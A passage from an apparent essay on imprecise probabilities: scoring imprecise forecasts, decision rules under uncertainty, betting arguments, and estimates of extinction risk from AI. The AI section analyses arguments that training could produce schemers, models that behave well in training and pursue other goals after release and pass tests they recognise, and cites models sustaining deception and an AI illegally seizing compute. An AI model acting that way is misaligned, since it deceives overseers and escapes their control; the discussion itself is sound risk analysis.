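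| | Confident and right | Hedged and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured category (grade) | Moderate (0.90) | Enhanced (0.55) | None (0.85) |
| Category that occurs | Moderate | Enhanced | Moderate |
| Depth-of-truth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diffuseness | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Support margin | +0.78 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
| Ignorance | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Conditional necessity | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0 |
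| Information gain | +4.40 bits | +1.80 bits | −1.68 bits |

Lawson constructed these three cases to illustrate the scorecard, and the 800 days of forecasts in the same paper are simulated. The loss of 1.68 bits depends on how he adjusted the third forecast, which gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. That would mean an infinite loss, so he raised the probability to 0.01. Raising it only to 0.001 would make the loss about 5 bits.

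A forecaster who gives every category grade 1 gets a depth-of-truth of 1, a diffuseness of 1 and a support margin of 0, so the scorecard shows that the forecast is vague. Giving every category grade 1 is also the usual way to express complete ignorance with a possibility function, but the forecast's ignorance score is 0, because that score measures how far the highest grade falls short of 1.

The conversion also gives each of the six categories a probability of 1/6, which is the principle of indifference applied to the Center's list. On a moderate-risk day this forecast would gain 2.4 bits, because such days make up only 3.2% of Lawson's historical record. It would lose 1.8 bits on the 60% of days with no risk, and about 0.9 bits on average.

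### Paying forecasters to be honest

A score can also influence what forecasters report. For single probabilities, a strictly proper score gives forecasters their best expected result only if they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes that an early fault has probability 0.3 and reports q expects a penalty of

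0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²,

which is smallest when q = 0.3. Lawson leaves open whether his scorecard has a comparable property.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a similar result for forecasts that are sets of probabilities. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. Any score that meets this condition must be the same for all forecasts.

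The vacuous set shows why, because it contains distributions that make each outcome certain. For someone who honestly holds this set, reporting it must score at least as well as any other report under each of these distributions, so no other report can score better whatever happens. A forecaster with a narrower set must still do at least as well by reporting that set as by reporting the vacuous one, so the two reports must earn the same score for every outcome the forecaster thinks has some chance of happening. A scoring rule that doesn't penalize honest vagueness therefore can't reward precision.

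Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the forecaster's probability range for an early fault is 0.1 to 0.8. The user announces a rule for reducing a range to one probability, such as taking the midpoint, and pays the forecaster a share of what the resulting action earns. The forecaster then has no reason to lie, but under the midpoint rule also has no reason to report the whole range rather than the single value 0.45, which leads to the same action.

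To fix this, the user can choose the weights on the two ends at random after the forecaster has reported. The forecaster knows how the user will draw the weights but not what they will be, so changing either end of the range could lead to a worse action under some weights. For every such change to carry this risk, each probability must have a different best action. A choice between inspecting a machine and leaving it alone doesn't meet this condition, because the same action is best over a wide range of probabilities. The user could instead choose how much to spend on the inspection. Singh and colleagues prove that the method works under their assumptions but leave applications in machine learning to later research.

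In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that the earlier theorem conflicts with what they call strict immodesty, the demand that rational people regard their own opinion as the only rational one on grounds of accuracy. Under this demand, if Jules gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Jim gives it 0.901, Jules must consider Jim irrational. They reject the demand and require only that people do not consider their own opinion irrational. That seems a reasonable standard for an opinion, but a forecaster who regards several reports as equally good still has no incentive to choose the honest one.

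Konek instead separates two kinds of error. A forecaster can endorse a bet that loses, or fail to endorse one that wins. Someone with a vacuous opinion endorses only bets that cannot lose, and so makes no errors of the first kind but many of the second. A score adds up both kinds, weighted as its designer chooses. Konek hopes that for every coherent opinion, however vague, there is some score under which no other opinion does better in every possible outcome. The 2023 paper makes progress towards proving this but does not complete the proof.

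### Whether to inspect the machine early

Suppose again that T is the exact hour of the fault and lies between 1 and 100. The engineers can inspect the machine before starting it, which costs 1 and removes the defect. Otherwise they wait for the scheduled inspection at hour 10, and a fault before then costs L.

| | Fault due before hour 10 | Fault due later |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect early | 1 | 1 |
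| Wait | L | 0 |

If an early fault has probability p, the expected loss from waiting is pL, so engineers who minimise expected loss inspect when p is above 1/L. With L = 5, only the engineer who works in hours waits, as in the earlier choice about cancelling the run. All three engineers wait when L is below 1.1 and inspect when it is above 11. Between those values, the decision can depend on which parameter an engineer uses.

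Other rules need only the set of possible outcomes. Minimax loss means choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 1 for inspecting and L for waiting, so the engineers inspect whenever L is greater than 1.

An act's regret is how much more it loses than the act that would have been best in hindsight, and minimax regret chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Inspecting has a regret of 1 if the fault was due later, and waiting has a regret of L − 1 if the fault comes early. The engineers therefore inspect only when L − 1 is greater than 1, which means L exceeds 2.

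| Rule | Inspect early when | Choice for L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, uniform in T | L > 11 | Wait |
| Expected loss, uniform in log T | L > 2 | Inspect |
| Expected loss, uniform in 1/T | L > 1.1 | Inspect |
| Minimax loss | L > 1 | Inspect |
| Minimax regret | L > 2 | Inspect |

Minimax loss and minimax regret give the same answer whether the unknown is expressed in hours, logarithms or rates. But minimax regret can depend on which other acts are available. Suppose L is 2.5, so that the engineers inspect. They then learn that they could run the machine at double speed, which would save 1 if the fault was due later and lose 6 if it was due early. This raises the largest regret for inspecting from 1 to 2, because inspecting would also mean missing the saving. The largest regret is 1.5 for waiting and 5 for double speed. Under minimax regret, the engineers should now wait, although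 they have learned nothing about the fault and would never choose double speed. Singh and colleagues warn that rules of this kind let people manipulate a decision by adding or removing options.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives weight w to an act's worst outcome and 1 − w to its best. Under this rule, the engineers inspect when wL is greater than 1. The weight takes the place of a probability in this rule, but it represents the engineers' caution and is the same for every event they call possible.

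### Rules that leave both acts open

Someone with a set of probability distributions could narrow down their options only as far as the set supports. An act is E-admissible if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set. It is maximal if no other single act has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set.

If the engineers include all distributions on the range, both acts pass both tests for L = 5, because waiting is best when an early fault has probability 0 and inspecting is best when it has probability 1.

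The tests can differ when there are three acts. Suppose a sensor costs 0.6 and reduces the damage from an early fault from 5 to 3, so its expected loss is 0.6 + 3p. Waiting is better than the sensor when p is below 0.3, and inspecting is better when p is above about 0.13. The sensor is therefore not E-admissible, because at every probability at least one of the other acts is better. It is still maximal, because neither of them is better at all probabilities.

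These rules are attractive mainly because they never force the engineers to act on an arbitrary prior, but they can permit too much. With the set of all distributions, waiting remains acceptable even if L is a million, because some distributions in the set make an early fault impossible.

A more informative set of distributions can settle whether to inspect. If the fault occurs at random and T is only the average waiting time, the probability of a fault before hour 10 is at least 0.095. Waiting then has an expected loss above 1 whenever L exceeds about 10.5, so inspection has the lower expected loss under every distribution in the set, and both rules require it.

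### What bets reveal

Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability because people could otherwise accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose an engineer would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the fault comes before hour 10, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it does not. Someone could sell the engineer both tickets for £1.20 and pay out only £1. The engineer can avoid this loss only if the two prices add up to no more than £1. If the engineer must also be willing to sell at the same prices, the prices must add up to exactly £1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1.

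The argument assumes that a person has one price for buying and selling. An engineer who thinks the probability is between 0.1 and 0.8 could buy the first ticket for up to 10p, sell it for 80p or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can turn these refusals into a certain loss. Ordinary traders also buy for less than they sell, so declining both sides of a bet does not look irrational in itself.

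The philosopher Adam Elga gives a stronger version of the objection. Applied to the machine, it involves two bets, offered one after the other.

- Bet A wins £15 if the fault comes before hour 10 and loses £10 otherwise.
- Bet B loses £10 if the fault comes before hour 10 and wins £15 otherwise.

Taking both Bet A and Bet B guarantees a profit of £5. Bet A has a positive expected value when the probability of an early fault is above 0.4, and Bet B has one when it is below 0.6, so anyone with a single probability accepts at least one of them. The engineer, whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, may refuse each bet and miss the guaranteed profit.

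A defender can reply that the engineer should judge the two offers together. Accepting both is better than refusing both whatever happens, so refusing both is not maximal. This reply works for someone who knows about both offers in advance and sticks to a plan. The drawback is that an engineer who has refused Bet A must then accept Bet B to follow the plan, even though the range alone would permit refusing it.

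Operators often cannot refuse both sides of a bet, since leaving a machine alone is also a choice. But their choices need not reveal a probability. Someone who inspects when L = 5 acts as if an early fault had a probability of at least 0.2. Under minimax loss, the same person would also pay 1 to avoid a loss of 5 from a late fault, and would pay as much as 4.90 to avoid either loss. No single probability distribution explains both prices. Paying both would be foolish, since it would cost 9.80 to avoid a certain loss of 5. The worst-case rule avoids this mistake only when the person compares buying both protections with buying neither.

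### The case against a precise best guess

An example from Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler counts against simply choosing a best guess and using it consistently. An urn holds ten balls, three red and seven of unknown colours. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 0.3, but the evidence supports no particular number above that. Indifference between red and not red for each unknown ball gives 0.65, while indifference between red, blue and green gives about 0.53. Joyce holds that an opinion should be no more definite than the evidence, which here means a range from 0.3 to 1.

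They also imagine a coin found near a factory that makes only coins with a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of landing heads. A best guess of 1/2 describes a coin the factory never makes. The interval from 1/4 to 3/4 also includes chances that none of the factory's coins have, so a set containing just the two values describes the evidence better.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, who judge beliefs by their accuracy, instead regard the theorem about scores as a further reason to reject imprecise beliefs. A critic could add that someone without a best guess still needs a decision rule, and that the rule may be equivalent to using a single probability. In the choice about the machine, for example, minimax regret leads to the same choices as a probability of 1/2.

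The comparison holds only for that choice. If the engineers considered protection against a fault in each of three separate periods, using minimax regret would amount to giving each period a probability of 1/2, and those probabilities would add up to 1.5. The critic is right that a rule involves a judgement about caution, and the engineers should state that judgement. A best guess makes it easier to compare options and score forecasts, but it hides whether the number comes from many trials or from a choice of parameter.

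### Precaution against everything

The main practical complaint about three-valued forecasts is that they cannot rank dangers. If two events are both merely possible, the labels do not show which is more likely, and a worst-case rule seems to require protection against both.

Part of the complaint comes from considering dangers one at a time. Suppose a machine has ten possible defects, each of which could cause a loss of 5 and costs 1 to remove. Applying minimax loss to each defect separately leads to removing all ten, at a cost of 10. But if only one defect can be present, doing nothing loses at most 5, so applying the rule to the whole machine leads to leaving it alone. If all ten defects could cause losses together, doing nothing could lose 50, and removing them all would be best. The answer depends on which combinations of defects are possible, which a list of individual defects doesn't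 show.

The set of outcomes is also enough to rank some precautions. An operator with money for only one should prefer protection against any fault before hour 20 to protection against faults before hour 10 at the same price, because the first covers everything the second does. When neither precaution covers everything the other does, minimax loss favours guarding against the danger with the larger loss. But if the losses are equal, it gives no reason to guard against a common danger rather than a very rare one.

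This remaining part of the complaint is justified, and is most serious when a forecaster has discarded information. In the model where the fault occurs at random, the probability of a fault between hours 10 and 20 is at most one quarter for every prior on T. If such a fault would cost 3 and preventing it would cost 1, the expected saving is at most 0.75, so the precaution is not worth buying. But an operator who hears only that the fault is possible would buy the precaution under both minimax loss and minimax regret.

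Worst-case rules can also lead to too little precaution. Suppose nobody can rule out that the early inspection might itself damage the machine and cause the loss L. The worst outcome is then 1 + L for inspecting and L for waiting, so minimax loss favours waiting, however large L is. A rough limit on each probability would be enough to avoid this. With L = 20, if the inspection causes such damage at most 1% of the time and an early fault has a probability of at least 0.095, the expected loss is at most 1.2 for inspecting and at least 1.9 for waiting.

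## Forecasts of catastrophe from advanced AI

Forecasters do not agree on even a rough limit for the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI. One group has put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at one in four, and another has put it at one in a thousand. Some arguments for a high probability start by counting the goals an AI system could have.

### Counting possible goals

A counting argument concludes that an outcome is likely because it occurs in most of the possibilities considered. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined such an argument about scheming, which he defined as behaving well in training to gain power later. Suppose a model detects that it is in training and predicts that bad behaviour would lead its developers to change its goals. If it has any goal that extends beyond training, it has a reason to score well now and pursue that goal after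 release.

The argument then compares the goals that lead to high scores. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as doing what its developers intend, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because each gives it the same reason to cooperate during training. More of the high-scoring goals therefore belong to schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

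Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version of the argument. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are trained with standard methods and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

A broader version of the argument concerns dangerous goals in general. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with nearly any long-term goal, so a very capable system could harm people as a side effect unless its goal included their welfare in the right way. Proponents infer that a dangerous system is likely if only a few of the possible goals include people's welfare in this way.

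### The objection from indifference

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that these arguments rest on the principle of indifference. Dangerous goals may outnumber safe ones, but that makes a dangerous goal more likely only if each goal is about equally probable. Belrose and Pope pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, meaning they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones.

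For example, ten new images with ten possible labels each can be labelled in 10^10 ways, only one of which is completely correct. A forecaster who considers every labelling equally likely gives a trained network one chance in ten billion of labelling every image correctly, yet good image classifiers do this most of the time.

Other critics compare the argument with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is long depends on which feature of the chord is assumed to be uniformly distributed. Similarly, there is no agreed way to list the goals an AI could have. A forecaster could count them as sentences, as computer programs or as settings of a network's weights, or could divide them into "safe" and "dangerous" and give each category a probability of one half. Even a complete list of goals would only roughly describe networks with billions of weights, and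 a small share of the goals could correspond to a large share of the networks.

### Do all natural descriptions agree?

Defenders of the counting argument can reply that the comparison with Bertrand's chord overstates the critics' case. His three answers range from 1/4 to 1/2, whereas nearly every natural way of describing goals seems to make safe ones very rare. If a goal is safe only when 20 separate yes-or-no features are right, about one goal in a million is safe. If each feature has three options instead of two, the share is about one in 3.5 billion. A forecaster who used either figure would expect a dangerous goal.

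Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a related argument about the computer game Minecraft, in which players build structures from blocks. A world with a billion cells and 440 possible contents for each cell has 440^(10^9) states. Almost none of them contains a city anyone would want, so a state chosen uniformly at random would almost certainly be a disaster for a player who had spent years building one. Such a state would also be very unlikely to contain the city the player would hate most, so Marklund and colleagues distinguish an outcome unrelated to human wishes from a malicious one.

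They argue that the result does not depend on the uniform distribution. In the programming language Python, 12 symbols can specify that distribution. A distribution that favoured good cities would have to describe something about them, which would presumably take more than 12 symbols. They expect the same in every commonly used language, but concede that someone could construct a language in which the best city is the easiest state to describe. They consider such languages pathological, and leave open whether a deeper reason explains why desirable states are complicated to describe in ordinary languages.

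This is a better position than the engineers were in, since three ordinary descriptions of the faulty machine gave probabilities from 0.09 to 0.91. It supports the claim that a goal chosen without regard to human wishes would probably be dangerous, but developers do not choose goals that way. Marklund and colleagues use the unrelated outcome only as a standard for how bad a result is, and let an agent's behaviour depend on what its designer wants.

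### What training selects

The main reply is that a kind of system can be rare among possible designs but common among the systems people build. Of all the genomes that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a minute share would give it legs. Many such animals have legs anyway, because evolution did not draw genomes at random.

Training could likewise overcome long odds. The answers to about 20 yes-or-no questions can offset odds of a million to one, and a large training set contains far more information than that. However, the information helps only if it distinguishes safe goals from dangerous ones. In Carlsmith's argument it does not, because a schemer and an honest model earn the same scores.

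An overfitted network, which has memorised its training images, can earn the same training score as one that will do well on new images. Training still tends to produce the second kind, so a training method can strongly favour some networks over others with equal scores, but this does not show that it favours honest models over schemers. Developers can also detect memorisation by testing a network on new images, whereas a schemer that recognised a new test could pass it.

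Defenders of the count can use it as a forecast only if they show that training selects among high-scoring models in roughly the proportions they have counted. Critics who want to conclude that scheming is unlikely must show that training favours safe goals among those with equal scores, and that it will still do so for systems that can tell when they are being tested. It is not enough for critics to show that the defenders rely on indifference. Experiments on how training shapes a model's goals could help either side, but further counting would not help them settle these questions.

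A count can still be weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10% to the idea that training resembles a random draw from the counted goals, in which case a dangerous goal is almost certain. Otherwise, the forecaster thinks a dangerous goal has a probability of 5%. The overall probability is

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145.

Giving the count a 10% weight raises the probability from 5% to 14.5%. Whether safe goals are one in a million or one in a trillion makes almost no difference, because the result depends mainly on the 10%, which has to be estimated from knowledge of training.

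### From one in four to one in a thousand

Forecasters who state a probability of extinction rarely derive it by counting goals. Lohn describes a study that compared a "concerned" group with a group of "skeptics", whose estimates of 0.25 and 0.001 differ by a factor of 250.

The Principle of Indifference alone could produce widely different forecasts of extinction, depending on how a forecaster describes the possibilities. Someone who gives equal probability to extinction and survival gets a 1/2 chance of extinction, while someone who gives equal probability to every number of survivors from zero to eight billion gets about one in eight billion. A forecaster who divides the path to extinction into two steps and gives each a probability of 1/2 gets 1/4, but dividing the same path into ten such steps gives 1/1,024.

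The groups' reported reasons were different, however. Lohn says the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct swayed the concerned group, while the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. So they mostly disagreed about which evidence is relevant and how far to trust an argument. Moderate disagreements of this kind can also compound into a large one, since four steps with a probability of 0.71 each give 0.25, while four at 0.18 each give 0.001.

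Lohn adds that the groups might even agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe. Both could have a belief of 0.0005 in extinction, with the skeptics placing a weight of 0.4995 on the evidence against it and the concerned group only 0.0015. Under his formula, which ignores the weight left to ignorance, these figures give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. Nobody asked the forecasters for these weights, so this is only one possible explanation. In this case, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against extinction, which readers could not tell from the two probabilities alone.

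### Priors from comparable events

Forecasters can also start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one being forecast. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected such classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. These classes give prior probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1/10,000 to 1/6.

| Reference class | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
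|---|---|---|
| Extinctions after a more capable species or genus arises | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Part of this range reflects real differences between the classes. An asteroid does not pursue goals, and a faulty car is a poor guide to an intelligent adversary. But the figures can vary just as much within a class. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only comparable newcomer, the extinction rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also treats the newcomer as a typical great ape. Because the other great apes have apparently caused no extinctions, he divides the rate by the eight great ape species and gets about 6%. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

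The historical record is the same in all three calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of class. This resembles Keynes's example of the man whose country is unknown, in which the probability depends on how someone divides the map. But the choice of class need not be arbitrary, because whether an advanced AI would resemble humans more than it resembles gorillas is partly a factual question that people can learn more about.

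The class of inventions has a similar problem. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys's prior for an unknown chance, as developers can after a clean series of test runs. After n harmless inventions, the probability that the next one causes extinction is then

0.5/(n + 1).

Counting seven broad categories of threatening invention gives 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%. These are close to the ends of Freitas-Groff's range for this class. A uniform prior would roughly double both figures, so the estimate here depends more on how the inventions are grouped than on the shape of the prior.

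Even the method of averaging has a large effect. Across all the classes, the weighted arithmetic mean for a 50-year period is about 3.8%, while the geometric mean, which gives more influence to very small numbers, is about 0.03%. Freitas-Groff presents the figures as rough starting points and encourages readers to adjust them.

There is therefore no single figure for how much of the disagreement comes from how people describe the problem. For the reference classes, the choice of description can produce a range as wide as the published one, but the reasons the two groups of forecasters gave suggest that they disagree mainly about evidence. A useful test would be whether two forecasters still disagree after accepting the same history and the same account of how AI systems behave. Any remaining disagreement would come from their priors.

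### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or a good record of personal judgement. Asteroid forecasts meet this standard because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and can use nuclear test data to work out how much dust would cause a global famine. Nobody has comparable data or theory about losing control of an AI system.

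They also cite a forecasting tournament in late 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with a strong record on other questions, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave estimates close to zero. The participants mostly supported their estimates with the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

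A good record on ordinary questions may not show that a forecaster estimates small probabilities well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters for giving a low probability to what happens. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score.

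These figures are high because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament about rare events could therefore reveal forecasters who exaggerate small risks. The more serious part of the objection would remain, because the tournament would not show that skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies carries over to human extinction.

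Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. In addition, the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that occurs, so a forecaster with only a vague range does better to report its upper end. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

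A reader's reply to the essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader also asks why policies should not be required to help if the risk is high. This criticism seems fair. The burden of proof is a principle about when governments may coerce people, and someone can accept it without thinking that extinction is unlikely.

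Another reader argues that a policymaker who sees a figure of 1% needs to know which precautions the forecaster assumed. If people were sure to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Scientists can calculate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody intervened. It is harder to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because companies work on making systems controllable as part of making them useful.

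Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating a survey median as a measured risk, but their case against using probabilities at all is weaker. A government that rejects the numbers must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and the rules described earlier for deciding without probabilities all require some judgement about how cautious to be.

### Can evidence settle the disagreement?

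*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that the probability of catastrophe from AI is not canonical. It defines a canonical probability as one that stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical by this definition, even though no such impact has happened in recorded history, because routine observations force different models of orbits to agree.

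The essay treats a framework as a programming language and halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit needed to state it in that language. Suppose high-risk explanations take five fewer bits than low-risk ones in one framework and five more in another. The odds on the high-risk group are then 32 to 1 in the first framework and 1 to 32 in the second. If extinction has a probability of 0.5 under high-risk explanations and 0.01 under low-risk ones, its overall probability is 0.49 in the first framework and 0.025 in the second.

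Evidence could reverse those odds only if it favoured one group of explanations by a factor of about a thousand. The essay's central claim is that another year without a catastrophe fits both groups equally well, so the odds hardly change. Some news could even increase the disagreement between the frameworks. If a new model finds many serious software flaws, one forecaster may conclude that capabilities are outpacing control, while another may expect the scare to lead to better regulation.

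The frameworks can differ only by a limited amount, because translating an explanation from one language into another adds a fixed number of bits. But the conclusion depends on an assumption, built into the essay's definition of the problem, that the evidence does not favor one explanation over another. This is false for some explanations. If AI carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, ten safe years would have a probability of 0.90 and would be only weak evidence against that risk, but a thousand safe years would have a probability of only 0.00004. The essay's claim that even a thousand safe years would leave the priors unchanged therefore holds only for theories that place the danger later still, such as those that tie it to a level of capability that no system has reached.

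Critics also reply that forecasters have much more evidence than the absence of a catastrophe. If astronomers on a planet that had never suffered an impact saw a moon-sized object heading towards it, they could use physics to predict the result. Similarly, people can learn about algorithms, economics and politics, and the rival views of AI depend on claims about all of these. The essay's defender can answer that astronomers agree about gravity, whereas the dispute about AI is over which causes are at work. That describes the present disagreement well, but it does not show that no experiment could resolve it.

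The essay separately objects to forecasts of a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" because no finite record can settle whether a loss is permanent. A recovery might always come later, so any practical test will misclassify some futures. This is a good reason to ask about extinction by a certain date instead. The objection does not affect the estimates for 2070 or 2100, which have a definite deadline.

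For disputes about evidence, the essay recommends that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources. This seems the most useful part of the argument, because both sides would have to derive a prediction from their theories before the catastrophe.

### What happens when the forecast has only three labels

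A three-valued forecast avoids the disputes about priors and can answer some questions about AI. Lohn mentions evidence that AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and a study in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Neither behaviour is impossible, at least in an experiment. One confirmed case of an AI agent entering an outside system without authorisation would likewise show that such intrusions are not impossible.

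This kind of evidence does not show that every later step towards a catastrophe is possible. For example, Lohn notes that experts do not know how much people would defer to an AI system's advice in a real crisis.

To cause extinction, a system might have to avoid shutdown, obtain resources and defeat human attempts to stop it. Each step could be possible on its own without all three being possible together, just as the faulty machine could overheat or have an empty coolant tank but never both.

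Extinction from AI is not certain, since people could stop building more capable systems or learn to control them. It is "possible" only in the sense that no one has ruled it out. A forecaster who included only outcomes that someone had shown to be possible, which Betz calls verified, might leave extinction out, while one who included every outcome that no one had ruled out would keep it.

The label adds little to what most people in the debate already accept. It applies to a probability of 0.25 and to one of 0.001, and would also apply to an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention as a danger that governments reasonably ignore. People disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction from AI, and a label that covers all these cases cannot help them decide.

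### What a proof of impossibility would require

A forecaster could make the label more informative by proving that some kinds of catastrophe cannot happen. This may be practical for a narrow system. If a program can only choose chess moves and is connected only to a display, its designers can list its outputs and check that none does damage directly. The proof would still depend on the hardware working as they believe and on how people respond to the moves.

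For advanced AI in general, the proof would have to cover every system that people might build, every goal it might have, and every way it might act on the world. As with the black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, refuting the known scenarios would not be enough. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in assessing the risks of frontier AI. It divides catastrophic events into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. Analysts assessing the risks of a medicine can usually start from a known list of harms, such as liver damage, and estimate how often each occurs, but the list for AI is incomplete.

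They propose having one team write detailed scenarios while insurers separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The idea comes from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. Repeating the exercise would move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. It could also reduce excessive fear, because a scenario may look less plausible once someone spells out each step.

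This process is a sensible way to look for dangers that a forecast has missed, but it cannot show that none remain. The insurers also need probabilities, so they face the problem of priors for every scenario without precedent. A long search that found no route to extinction would be some evidence that extinction won't happen, but it would not rule it out.

### Whose uncertainty a prior expresses

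A forecaster who uses a prior should make clear whose opinion it represents. In models of AI systems, researchers commonly treat the prior as the agent's initial uncertainty about what people want. Marklund and colleagues instead treat it as the uncertainty of the designer, who has to decide whether to deploy the agent.

They divide this uncertainty into two kinds. Empirical uncertainty comes from not knowing how the world works. Specification uncertainty comes from not having had time to write down something one could in principle describe. They assume that designers could eventually specify their own preferences, so uncertainty about those preferences is entirely specification uncertainty. More observation reduces empirical uncertainty, while careful thought can reduce specification uncertainty without new data.

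The prior then affects whether a design counts as catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues compare the agent's expected value, V, with the value of not deploying it, B, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, U. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ ηU + (1 − η)B.

At η = 0, this requires only that the agent does no better than leaving things alone. At η = 1, its expected value must be as low as that of the unrelated course of events. The paper's example world is a grid of squares, and the designer wants to be near one square and far from another. With the paper's settings, B is about 7.8 and U is 0, so an expected value of 3.9 or less would be catastrophic to degree 0.5.

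Suppose an agent in this world would achieve a value of 10 if it worked and 0 if it failed. A designer who gives failure a probability of 0.001 expects a value of 9.99 and would deploy the agent. A designer who gives failure a probability of 0.25 expects 7.5, which is worse than leaving things alone. They reach opposite decisions about the same agent, using the same definition, because they have different priors.
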